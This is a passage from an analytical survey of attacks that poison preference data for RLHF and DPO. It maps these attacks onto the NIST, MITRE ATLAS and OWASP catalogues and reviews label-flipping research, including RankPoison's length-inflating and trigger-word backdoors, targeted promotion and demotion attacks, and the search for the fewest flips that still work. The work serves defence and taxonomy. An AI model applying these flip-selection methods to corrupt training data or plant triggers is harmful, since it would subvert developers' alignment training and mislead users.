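Both methods work on a model that has already learned its restrictions. An attacker who corrupted the feedback could instead prevent the model from learning them, with much the same result. It is unclear whether this would count as misuse enablement, because there would be no working restriction to circumvent. The index suggests it would not, since it lists only prompt injection under misuse, but NIST's diagram of generative attacks appears to connect data poisoning and backdoor poisoning with misuse as well.

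The glossary has no entry for RLHF, reward models or preference data. It defines reinforcement learning as learning from feedback that comes from an environment. This definition fits a program that learns a video game from its score, but it doesn't indicate that the feedback may come from a person with something to gain.

### Who controls the labels

The label limit is an odd capability, because it means the attacker cannot control the training labels. It defines clean-label poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues consider realistic for malware detection, where anti-virus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels.

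They also explain why research on targeted poisoning has concentrated on clean labels. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several samples with the wrong label, and the model will learn that label. Researchers have mostly studied the harder case, in which the attacker has to achieve the same effect through the samples alone.

Preference data usually reverses these roles, since the annotator supplies only the label. Research on targeted poisoning has mostly passed over attackers who control labels, because that control makes the attack too easy. Paid annotators ordinarily have that control.

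The taxonomy's generative half may omit label control because much of it concerns pre-training, where anyone who controls the text also controls the answers the model learns to predict. This is also largely true of supervised fine-tuning, but not of training on human feedback, where people judge responses they did not write.

From that point on, "training data control" covers people in different positions. Someone who plants a web page controls its content but not any preference labels. An annotator chooses the better of two responses without being able to edit either. A user who asks a chatbot a question and rates its answer controls the prompt and the rating, but not the answer. All of them control part of the training data, but a developer has to look in a different place for each.

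The index has the same gap. It gives codes to clean-label poisoning (.012) and clean-label backdoors (.021) but not to label flipping. NIST also defines label flipping in two ways. In the glossary, the attacker can change only the labels, which fits the annotator's role. In the main text, the attacker generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels, which could include adding new items.

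The main text introduces label flipping as a form of availability poisoning that may require a large percentage of poisoned samples. This is reasonable for attacks meant to ruin the whole model, but attacks with narrow aims can need far fewer. In the most extreme case, Wu and colleagues reached their goal by poisoning only 0.3% of the data.

The closest match to the annotator's case is subpopulation poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues describe under targeted poisoning of predictive models. The attacker affects every input of a certain kind, such as all records that share some feature. Prompts about phones would be such a group. For text, attackers flip labels. They need little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned samples grows with the size of the group. This attack has no identifier of its own either.

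### Coding three attacks on feedback

Three cases show how these gaps would affect the use of NIST's codes. The first is the annotator. In the second, a supplier of preference data inserts pairs that teach a model to obey any request containing a secret word, as in NIST's own example. In the third, a chatbot trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a group of users agrees to ask it about vaccines and mark down every accurate answer. Wu and colleagues mention suppressing vaccine information as something an attacker might want to do.

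| Attack | Likely codes | What the codes leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator favours one phone maker | Integrity (.02): data poisoning (.013) or targeted poisoning (.024) | She controls only labels |
| Inserted pairs create a universal jailbreak | Integrity (.02): backdoor poisoning (.023); then misuse (.04): prompt injection (.018) | The backdoor came from preference pairs |
| Users mark down vaccine information | Availability (.01) or integrity (.02): data poisoning (.013) | The attackers rate answers they did not write |

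Which code fits the annotator's attack depends on how many prompts a targeted attack may affect. The glossary limits targeted poisoning to a small number of samples, which excludes a bias that appears whenever anyone asks about phones. In the half on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to particular user queries, which might include that bias. Their example is a model that produces bad summaries when a query contains a certain word or phrase. They call that word or phrase a trigger, so the example could equally be classed as backdoor poisoning.

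Someone who bought an expired web domain and filled it with praise for the same phone maker would receive the same code as the annotator, whichever code that is. Both attackers have the same goal and attack during training, and NIST describes both as having training data control. A developer could catch the domain buyer by comparing each downloaded page with a cryptographic fingerprint of the original, which is one of NIST's suggested measures. This kind of check would not catch the annotator, because the responses she judged are exactly what the model wrote. If a compliance product marked .013 as resolved once the web data passed its checks, the annotators would go unchecked.

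The jailbreak needs two codes because planting a backdoor and using it are separate acts. Different people may carry them out, since anyone who learns the secret word can type it. The code for planting the backdoor, .023, is the same whether it came from a scraped web page, a contractor's model answer or a preference pair. An investigator would need to know which, because the three are in different datasets and come from different suppliers.

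Whether the voting campaign belongs under availability or integrity is debatable. NIST's definition of availability for generative AI includes other people's consistent access to the system's outputs and functions, and users lose access to accurate answers about vaccines. But the model also produces what the attackers want, which makes the campaign an integrity violation. The class is .013 under either heading. The index also lists "misaligned outputs" (.027) under integrity, which seems to describe the campaign's effect well, but the section with that code covers only instructions that outsiders hide in documents or web pages for a model to read.

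None of the codes shows that the voters act after the chatbot's release, though NIST does recognise the danger of models that keep learning in use. Its real-world cases of poisoning are Tay, campaigns that sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a set of near-identical ransomware samples that misled the malware service VirusTotal. In each case, attackers relied on continual updates. As far as NIST describes the cases, they also supplied content for the system to learn from, whereas the voters supply judgements of content.

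### Whether preference poisoning needs its own class

One can reasonably argue for leaving the category broad. Vassilev and colleagues state that data poisoning applies to all learning paradigms, and they define it as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data. Preference labels are part of that data. Their taxonomy of attacks on predictive AI also does not distinguish between images, text and sound, and one could argue that it need not distinguish between label formats either. If comparisons had their own class, rankings, star ratings and scores from automated judges might each need one too.

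Vassilev and colleagues call NIST's definitions a starting point and do not intend them to be exhaustive. They aim to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. The field is too large for a taxonomy to give every variation a code and stay usable for long. By July 2024, one preprint server held more than 11,354 relevant references from 2021 onwards.

Wu and colleagues give the main reason for a finer distinction. They argue that relative preferences lead to attack goals that earlier threat models do not capture. Most earlier work on label flipping concerned attackers who wanted a classifier to make as many errors as possible. In their model, the attacker wants certain outcomes to rank above or below others. For promotion, the goal is

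$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{c \in C_T} \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[R_\theta(c) \geq R_\theta(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |\delta_i| \leq B$$

Here $C_T$ is the set of outcomes to promote, $P$ is the distribution of outcomes that will compete with them, and $R_\theta$ is the reward model the developer fits to the poisoned labels. Each $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to one label, and $B$ is the maximum number of labels the attacker can flip. The attacker picks the flips that make the target outcomes most likely to score at least as well as competing outcomes. A demotion attack minimises the same sum.

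This differs from an attack on a classifier. A spammer succeeds once the filter classifies his message as legitimate, whatever score other messages receive. A reward of 1.2 for praising a phone maker matters only relative to the rewards of other replies. It beats a reply that scores 0.5 and loses to one that scores 2. The annotator can therefore succeed without raising the score for praise, by lowering the scores of competing replies, but she cannot know what those replies will be. Wu and colleagues handle this by treating the outcomes in the dataset as a sample of future competitors, which assumes that future comparisons will resemble the recorded ones.

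The argument supports a separate class only to a point. Wu and colleagues keep their setting within data poisoning, calling it a "non-conventional variation" on the poisoning of supervised learning. They also point to closely related attacks on recommendation systems, where fake users push a product into as many people's top recommendations as possible, so ranking goals are not unique to learning from comparisons. Some attacks on preference data have no ranking goal at all. The supplier who plants a jailbreak, like anyone who plants a backdoor, wants a particular behaviour when the trigger appears.

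The attacker's capability would be a better basis for the distinction. NIST already gives clean-label poisoning its own code because the attacker supplies samples but cannot set their labels. The same reasoning supports a code for attackers who set labels but cannot change the samples. This new code would remain within data poisoning and cover the annotator and Wu and colleagues' attacker. The voters would fit it less well, since they also write the prompts. In the generative half, NIST would have to add control over labels to its list of capabilities and define labels to include ratings and automated scores. The supplier who inserts whole preference pairs also controls the text, so existing codes would suit that attack if the record named the training stage too.

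## Security catalogues: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

NIST's codes classify attacks, but a security team also needs to know which steps the attacker takes, whether anyone has carried them out before, and what would have stopped them. Security catalogues list attackers' steps or rank risks, and attach incidents and controls to the entries. The best-known ones for AI come from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a foundation known for its ranked list of security flaws in web applications. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a review by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends using such a catalogue because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

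### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into company networks, as CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains. The columns are tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into a system or causing damage. Each column lists techniques, the methods that achieve the goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Release 2026.05 (May 2026) has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. ATLAS adds AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to having the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

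ATLAS describes an attack as a path through several tactics, and one technique can serve more than one tactic. This overlap makes the tactics ambiguous as classes, but it does little harm because an attack does not have to fit under a single tactic. However, two analysts may describe the same attack by different paths.

Case studies record these paths. According to Practical DevSecOps, a training company, ATLAS labels each case an "incident" if it was observed in the wild or an "exercise" if it was a test or research. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding.

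Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity level, which shows how much evidence there is of its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting;
- demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system;
- realised: a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

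Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the matrix by maturity to decide what to deal with first.

### Poisoned training data and the Tay case

Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) is the ATLAS entry that covers most attacks on feedback. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, a copy of the entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences, defines the technique as modifying a dataset or its labels to embed vulnerabilities in models trained on it. The technique serves two tactics, Resource Development, in which the attacker prepares poisoned data for later use, and Persistence, in which the poisoned data gives the attacker a lasting foothold in the model. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists the technique's maturity as "realised".

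That rating covers the technique as a whole, so a team that filters for realised threats will see data poisoning near the top whether or not anyone has corrupted a preference label outside a laboratory. The definition also includes a later step in which inputs containing a backdoor trigger activate the vulnerability. This fits a supplier who plants a secret word in preference pairs, but not the annotator who favours one phone maker, or Tay, which is one of the technique's case studies.

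PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS record of the attack on Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. The record names users of the message board 4chan as the attackers and divides the attack into four steps:

1. AI Model Access: anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay.
2. Initial Access: the attackers reached the training data through their own conversations, which the record calls a feedback loop.
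3. Persistence: they repeatedly sent racist and offensive messages, and used a "repeat after me" command that made Tay say whatever they typed.
4. Impact: Tay began to produce abusive language unprompted, in conversations with people who had no part in the attack.

The last step is the evidence of poisoning. The "repeat after me" messages alone would show only a badly designed feature, because a bot can repeat an insult on command without having learned anything. The record omits how many messages the attackers sent and what share of the training data those messages made up, so Tay shows that outsiders can corrupt a model that learns from its users, but not how much data they need.

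"Feedback loop" also has a broader meaning here than in RLHF, since Tay's users supplied text rather than ratings. Microsoft could have screened that text for slurs before training on it, but the same screen would miss every dishonest rating, because a thumbs-down contains no offensive words.

### Preference data and RLHF in ATLAS

The ATLAS definitions of poisoned training data, poisoned models, eroded datasets and compromised data supplies do not mention preference pairs or reward models. The closest match to a dishonest annotator is Data (AML.T0010.002), a sub-technique of supply chain compromise. MITRE D3FEND's *Data* notes that companies often hire outside labelling services to create private datasets, and that an attacker can poison such a dataset by "modifying the labels being generated by the labeling service".

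This wording most naturally describes somebody who tampers with the service's work, but it can include an employee who takes bribes. Comparisons between two responses are also labels, so the entry covers the phone annotator, though it doesn't mention her. One of its mitigations is to keep a record of where the data came from, known as provenance. For her labels, that record would show only a legitimate contractor unless it also identified who made each label.

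Her effect on the model fits another entry better. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* lists training on poisoned data as one way to change a model's behaviour, and says the change may be limited to particular topics in a generative model. A bias towards one phone maker is such a change. An analyst could reasonably record all three entries, one for how she got in, one for what she did to the data and one for the result.

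ATLAS uses the word "preferences" in a context unrelated to training on human feedback. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who get a language model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, which is text that the agent reads when it next runs. Deleting the text removes the attack, whereas preference poisoning changes the model's parameters.

RLHF entered ATLAS as a defence in 2024, when a joint project between MITRE and companies including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase added a mitigation called Generative AI Model Alignment. Colter and colleagues give supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and a method of training safety instructions into the model as examples. NIST's 2023 edition also treated RLHF as a defence.

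The project considered attacks on alignment, but only on alignment that was already in place. The bank Standard Chartered helped identify the danger that attackers with access to a model's weights could undo its safety training. Colter and colleagues do not discuss attackers who corrupt the safety training while it takes place. A company that follows their advice to adopt RLHF has to hire annotators or collect ratings, which gives more people some control over its training data. The mitigation would be more useful if it referred readers to the entry on labelling services.

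### Model skewing and the two OWASP lists

OWASP publishes separate top-ten lists for machine learning in general and for applications built on large language models. The general list is dated 2023, and OWASP still describes it as a draft that changes frequently. Even the titles of entries have changed. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) lists ML06:2023 as "Corrupted Packages", while FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of a governance framework for financial firms, lists it as "ML Supply Chain Attacks". A risk register should therefore record each entry's title as well as its number.

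The eighth entry, model skewing, is the one that deals with feedback. The attacker manipulates the distribution of the training data so that the model behaves undesirably. According to Security Boulevard, the attacker does this by exploiting the feedback process in the system that a company uses to run and retrain its models. Astra, a security testing firm, gives the example of a shop's recommendation model that learns from manipulated feedback and then makes biased product suggestions. The phone annotator does something very similar with a chatbot.

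The general list has a separate entry for data poisoning (ML02:2023), so it distinguishes corrupted feedback from other corrupted training data, which neither ATLAS nor NIST does. *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, gives skewing a 5 for exploitability (easy) and a 2 for detectability (difficult), because testing may not reveal it. The entry assumes an attacker who understands the machine learning project, but chatbot users can give false feedback just by clicking the thumbs-down button.

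Its six recommended controls focus on the feedback. The company should restrict and log access to the feedback loop, verify that feedback is authentic, clean it before training, check it for anomalies, compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and retrain regularly on verified data.

OWASP's list for language model applications combines all forms of poisoning in its fourth entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which covers pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding (turning text into numerical vectors). RLHF could come under fine-tuning, but OWASP describes fine-tuning as adapting a model to specific tasks and mentions neither ratings nor preference data. Its scenarios involve falsified documents, toxic data, misleading text that gets past filters, and backdoors. OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack because it harms the model's ability to make accurate predictions. That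 definition fits preference comparisons as poorly as NIST's 2023 definition did.

OWASP's general machine learning list has an entry for manipulated feedback, but its list for language models, which depend most on human feedback, does not. A developer building a chatbot would naturally consult the language model list and could miss the relevant entry in the general one.

### One campaign of false ratings in three catalogues

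In the earlier example, users agree to mark down a chatbot's accurate answers about vaccines. In ATLAS, this attack can follow almost the same path as the Tay case. Each OWASP list has one main entry for it.

| Catalogue | Entries | Advice to the defender | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AI Model Access, then Data (AML.T0010.002), Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) and erosion of the model's integrity | Record the origin of data and components; check inputs; harden the model | The ratings really do come from users |
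| OWASP, machine learning | Model skewing (ML08:2023) | Control access to feedback; authenticate, clean and monitor it | The rating button has to stay open to the public |
| OWASP, language models | Data and model poisoning (LLM04:2025) | Track and version data; vet vendors; monitor training and outputs | The attackers are customers, not vendors |

A second ATLAS technique that could describe the final step of the attack is *Erode Dataset Integrity*, in which attackers damage a dataset to make it less useful, reduce trust in it and waste its owners' time. That would fit vandals who rate at random. The vaccine campaigners want the developer to trust the ratings and use them, so eroding the model's integrity describes their attack better.

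However, the controls for that step help little. PromptRiskDB lists detecting adversarial inputs, cleaning inputs, hardening the model and combining several models. A question about vaccines is an ordinary input, so there is nothing to detect or clean. Several reward models trained on the same ratings will probably learn the same bias.

The advice on model skewing is better, though some of it needs adapting. According to the entry, only authorised staff should have access to the feedback loop, which is impossible if the public can submit ratings. The rule still makes sense for the database that stores the ratings. Digital signatures can show that a rating came from a certain account and that nobody altered it on the way. They stop outsiders from forging ratings, but they don't stop campaigners from submitting ratings through their own accounts.

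Anomaly detection is the most promising of the six controls, provided that the developer monitors ratings by topic. Suppose that ordinary users leave a million ratings in a month, 500 of them on answers about vaccines, and that 300 campaigners each leave two more on those answers. The 600 hostile ratings are about 0.06% of the total but about 55% of those on vaccines. They would barely change the overall number of ratings but would more than double the number on vaccines. An alarm would not prove that there was a campaign, since a news story about vaccines could produce a similar jump.

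Checking the model against actual outcomes would also work fairly well here, because the developer can compare the chatbot's answers with medical references. The same control would do much less against the annotator, because there is no such reference for judging which phone maker deserves praise.

Two of OWASP's recommendations for language models are useful additions. Version control for datasets lets the developer return to the ratings from before the campaign, once somebody has noticed it. Storing user-supplied information in a searchable database lets the developer adjust it without retraining. Doing this with ratings would prevent the attack, but the developer would have to stop training on them and would lose any improvement they were bringing to the model. OWASP also advises monitoring training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, but this could mislead the developer. When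 most ratings on a topic are hostile, a reward model fits them easily, and the honest minority produces the larger errors.

A defender facing this campaign would do best to start with the model skewing entry in one OWASP list and add version control from the other. ATLAS is more useful for reconstructing the attack afterwards and showing a sceptical manager that something similar has happened before.

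### The growth of agent techniques

ATLAS has changed much faster than the OWASP lists in the past year, mainly to cover agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision. The ATLAS website launched with 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021). MITRE counted 66 in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the November 2025 release. EC-Council, a certification body, gives the most recent count of mitigations.

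| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | About 101 | About 70 | 35 | 57 |

ATLAS gained about as many techniques in the eight months after September 2025 as in the four years before. The September release alone added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They include tampering with an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so any count needs a version number.

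MITRE can add entries soon after events. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with seven new techniques and four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February. Security researchers had found or demonstrated the weakness in all four, so a case does not require a criminal or a victim. One group put a malicious add-on in a public registry and exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make it look trustworthy. The add-on reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. This comes close to an attack on feedback, but the false signal of quality influenced people's choice of software instead of a model's training.

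The same MITRE report briefly mentions alignment, listing among OpenClaw's weaknesses its use of another company's language model without checking the fine-tuning data or safety alignment. MITRE proposes controlling access to stored models and data. This would keep intruders away from the files but would not reveal whether the supplier had trained the model on corrupted feedback.

What the catalogue covers probably depends as much on who contributes as on which attacks happen. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase, which produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. Five are banks and several sell security products. Microsoft is on the list, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. Most of these contributors have more reason to worry about an agent that leaks customer records than about annotators employed by the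 company that trained the agent's model.

MITRE also uses the recorded cases to set priorities. It looks for the techniques that recur most often, and treats maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the recurring techniques chokepoints. This approach makes sense for attacks that outsiders can observe or reproduce, such as a malicious web page that takes over an agent. But outsiders rarely see a company's preference data, and a dishonest comparison looks like an honest disagreement, so a successful attack on that data may never be recorded. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, although attackers may well prefer prompt injection because it is easier.

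ATLAS can include preference poisoning without an incident, because its lowest maturity level, "feasible", requires only that a technique has worked in research. Wu and colleagues' experiments on reward models meet that condition. A sub-technique for corrupted comparisons, linked to the mitigation that recommends RLHF, would fit the existing structure.

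## Attacks that change only the preference labels

NIST's index has no code for label flipping, but several research groups have measured how much an attacker can damage a model by reversing preference labels without editing any text. The damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker reverses and how broad a change she wants.

### A worked example

Suppose that annotators compare two responses, A and B, 100 times and favour A in 80 of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln(80/20) = 1.39, which predicts the same 80% share. If an attacker reverses 20 of the labels that favour A, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the gap falls to ln(60/40) = 0.41. If the attacker reverses 35 instead, the split becomes 45 to 55 and the gap falls to ln(45/55) = −0.20, so the reward model scores B higher than A.

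At the optimum, reinforcement learning then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The table uses $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting model that is equally likely to give either response.

| Labels flipped | Split, A to B | Reward gap | Trained model's odds for A | Chance of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 16 | 94% |
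| 20 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 35 | 45 to 55 | −0.20 | 0.67 | 40% |

The first 20 flips leave the order of the two responses unchanged, so a developer who checks only which one the reward model prefers won't notice the attack. But those flips make the trained model give B about 31% of the time instead of 6%. A weaker penalty makes the reversal more severe. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same 35 flips would reduce the odds for A to 0.13, and the model would give B about 88% of the time.

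Real datasets rarely contain many comparisons of the same two responses, so a reward model has to generalise from features that responses share, such as length, tone or the mention of a brand.

### Why chosen flips do more than random ones

The attacker in the example reverses only labels that favour A. Flipping 35 of the 100 labels at random would on average reverse 28 that favour A and 7 that favour B, leaving a split of 59 to 41. Random flips weaken a preference but on average reverse it only if they change more than half of the labels. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs only 31 flips to reverse the preference in this example.

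When pairs differ in their features, the choice matters in a second way. The strengths with which an honest label and a flipped one push the reward gap always add up to one, so reversing a label changes the total push by the same amount at every point in training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a version of this for DPO. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training. For a language model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, apart from a normalising term, flipping pair $i$ shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by

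$$\Delta g_i = o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x_i, a_i) - \psi(x_i, a_i')\big)$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The function $\psi$ gives the features of a response to prompt $x_i$. The value of $o_i$ is +1 if the original label prefers $a_i$ and −1 if it prefers $a_i'$. The formula does not contain the model's current parameters, so the effects of several flips add up.

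An attacker can therefore plan in advance, choosing flips whose shifts add up to the change that would make her target model the best fit to the data. Random flips produce shifts in many directions that partly cancel, and few of them help her reach that target. Yang and colleagues show that linear reward models in RLHF have the same property. In a full neural network, the shift from each flip depends on the current parameters, so such a plan is less exact.

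### Promoting or demoting one outcome

Wu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which labels to flip to promote or demote a target outcome. Their gradient-based method treats each label as a continuous number, estimates how a small change in it would affect the fitted reward model, and flips the labels with the largest estimated effect. The attacker does not know the random values that the victim's training will start from, so the method averages its estimates over many possible starts. It cannot be used on large networks because it has to invert a matrix whose size grows with the model.

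Rank-by-distance, which takes less computation, needs no such estimate. It promotes an outcome by reversing comparisons that similar outcomes lost, and demotes one by reversing comparisons that similar outcomes won. The attacker can measure similarity by comparing features, internal representations or scores from a reward model trained on clean data.

Wu and colleagues chose hard targets. They tried to promote the outcome that a clean reward model ranked lowest and to demote the one it ranked highest. They measured the success of promotion as the share of competing outcomes that the target equals or beats. They tested the attacks on safety comparisons for a language model, Amazon product reviews, simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Walker) and Atari games.

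| Setting | Pairs in the data | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons, LLaMA-7B | About 30,000 | 100% with 0.3% of labels flipped |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 60–70% with 1%, 100% with 5% |
| Hopper | 1,250 | Over 60% with 5%, about 90% with 10% |
| Reacher and Walker | 1,250 each | Just over 50% with 10% |
| Atari games | Not stated | Nearly 50% with 5% |

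The most alarming figure, from the language model experiment, has the weakest support. Wu and colleagues ran that experiment only once because of its cost, compared with five runs in every other setting, and they tested only the rank-by-distance attack. They also explain that the safety dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many of its outcomes are identical or nearly identical. An attacker can therefore find many comparisons that include a close copy of the target, and each label she flips contributes almost directly to her goal. The attack would probably need a higher poisoning rate on a dataset with more varied responses.

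The effect persisted after reinforcement learning. Without an attack, the model produced a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. It produced that response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed in most settings, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

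The gradient-based attack did better at promoting outcomes for the simulated robots, while rank-by-distance did much better on the Amazon reviews when the reward model was a neural network. Demotion was sometimes easier than promotion. In Hopper, flipping 1% of the labels, or about a dozen pairs, was almost always enough to demote an outcome. On the Amazon reviews, a linear reward model was harder to attack than the neural network, with full success requiring 10% of labels to be flipped instead of 5%, although the two models were about equally accurate on clean data.

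The success of rank-by-distance matters because the attack needs so little expertise. An annotator does roughly the same thing by eye when she favours whichever response most resembles the one she wants. The annotator who favours every reply that praises her phone maker already does this.

Wu and colleagues also prove that an attack planned on recorded outcomes will come close to the best possible attack on future ones if the sample is large enough. Their bound is very conservative. For a linear reward model with ten features, it requires about 700,000 sampled outcomes to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% probability. The experiments used far fewer, so the evidence that these attacks work on new outcomes comes mainly from the tests rather than the theorem.

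### Making every answer longer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, aimed at a general habit instead of a single outcome. Their attacker wants the model to write longer answers, because providers often charge by the token. She also wants to leave its safety training intact, since a visible loss of safety would give the attack away. Their method, RankPoison, selects pairs in three steps:

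1. Keep only pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one.
2. Remove pairs on which a clean reward model sees a large gap, because reversing those would do the most damage to safety.
3. Flip the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length.

They trained reward models on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 examples. They then used these reward models to train LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. In the main experiment, they flipped 5% of the labels.

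| Training data | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips among candidates | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without step 2 | 116 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

Wang and colleagues drew the random flips only from pairs that had passed the first step, so every flip rewarded a longer response. The table therefore shows what the second and third steps add, and flips drawn from the whole dataset would presumably have had less effect. The second step reduces the gain in length but avoids much of the harm to safety. Even so, harmful answers rose by about a third under RankPoison, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does not hurt safety alignment.

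RankPoison had no effect at a poisoning rate of 1%, and Wang and colleagues needed at least 3%. Wu and colleagues succeeded with 0.3% on closely related data and the same base model, but their attack had a narrower aim. It only had to raise one response above its competitors, which takes just enough flipped labels to outweigh the honest labels on similar responses. RankPoison aims to create a preference for length, which has to hold across every subject in the data and compete with all the honest comparisons in which the shorter answer won. A poisoning rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to the rate needed for an attack with a broader or narrower aim.

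The share of longer answers dropped noticeably when the attacker flipped more than 5% of the labels, because the second step had already limited the pool to a quarter of the dataset and the attacker had to use pairs with smaller differences in length.

The same method can plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels only on pairs whose prompts contained "How". Ordinary users had already written this word, so the attacker needs no control over the text, and a word this common does not look suspicious in the data. After training, 70% of answers to prompts with the trigger were longer than the clean model's, against 54% for other prompts. The attack also affected prompts without the trigger. Their answers grew 14% longer on average, against 24% with the trigger, and harmful answers to them rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

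Wang and colleagues also taught a model to use more exclamation marks. When they flipped 5% of labels towards responses with more of them, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. RankPoison also lengthened answers on LLaMA-13B and with HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. On OPT-6.7B, another open model, only 50.2% of answers were longer than the clean model's, so the effect was slight at most. Clean training had also worked badly on OPT-6.7B, which afterwards gave harmful answers 41% of the time.

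RankPoison's attacker knows the whole dataset and has a clean reward model for the second step. The reward model is not essential, because a public classifier of harmful text worked just as well. Wang and colleagues kept the requirement for the whole dataset and list it among the limitations of their work.

### Finding the smallest set of flips

An attacker who pays for every dishonest label will want to use as few as possible. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes how to start from an existing attack and search for one that has the same effect with fewer dishonest labels. The paper treats the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, which are the language model's internal representation of a response. Under this assumption, different patterns of labels can produce exactly the same reward model.

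A small case shows why. Suppose that an attack flips two pairs, and that the differences in features between their responses, added together, equal the difference for a third pair. If all three original labels favour the first response, flipping the third pair alone shifts the fitted reward by the same amount, so the attacker saves a flip. For a whole dataset, the search becomes

$$\min_{\zeta}\; \|\zeta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O), \quad 0 \leq \theta_O + \zeta \leq 1$$

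Here $\theta_O$ contains the original probability, for each pair, that a label favours the first response, and $\theta_A$ contains the same probabilities under the existing attack. Each column of $\Phi$ is the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The unknown $\zeta$ is the smaller change to the labels, and $\|\zeta\|_1$ is its total size over all pairs. A standard solver can handle problems of this kind.

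The first constraint contains one equation per feature, while $\zeta$ has one entry per pair. When pairs greatly outnumber features, many label patterns satisfy the equations, and the attacker can look for one that requires less change to the labels. In tests on artificial data, such reductions appeared once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. The formula allows fractional changes to labels, so the attacker must round the solution, making the result less exact unless several people label each pair.

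Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to the 5% of labels that RankPoison flips and trained three models with DPO: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs, the method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13%, with little or no loss of effect. On HH-RLHF, with 160,800 pairs, the reduction was 20% to 30%. There was no reduction on a set of 3,820 pairs, where every model had more features than training pairs.

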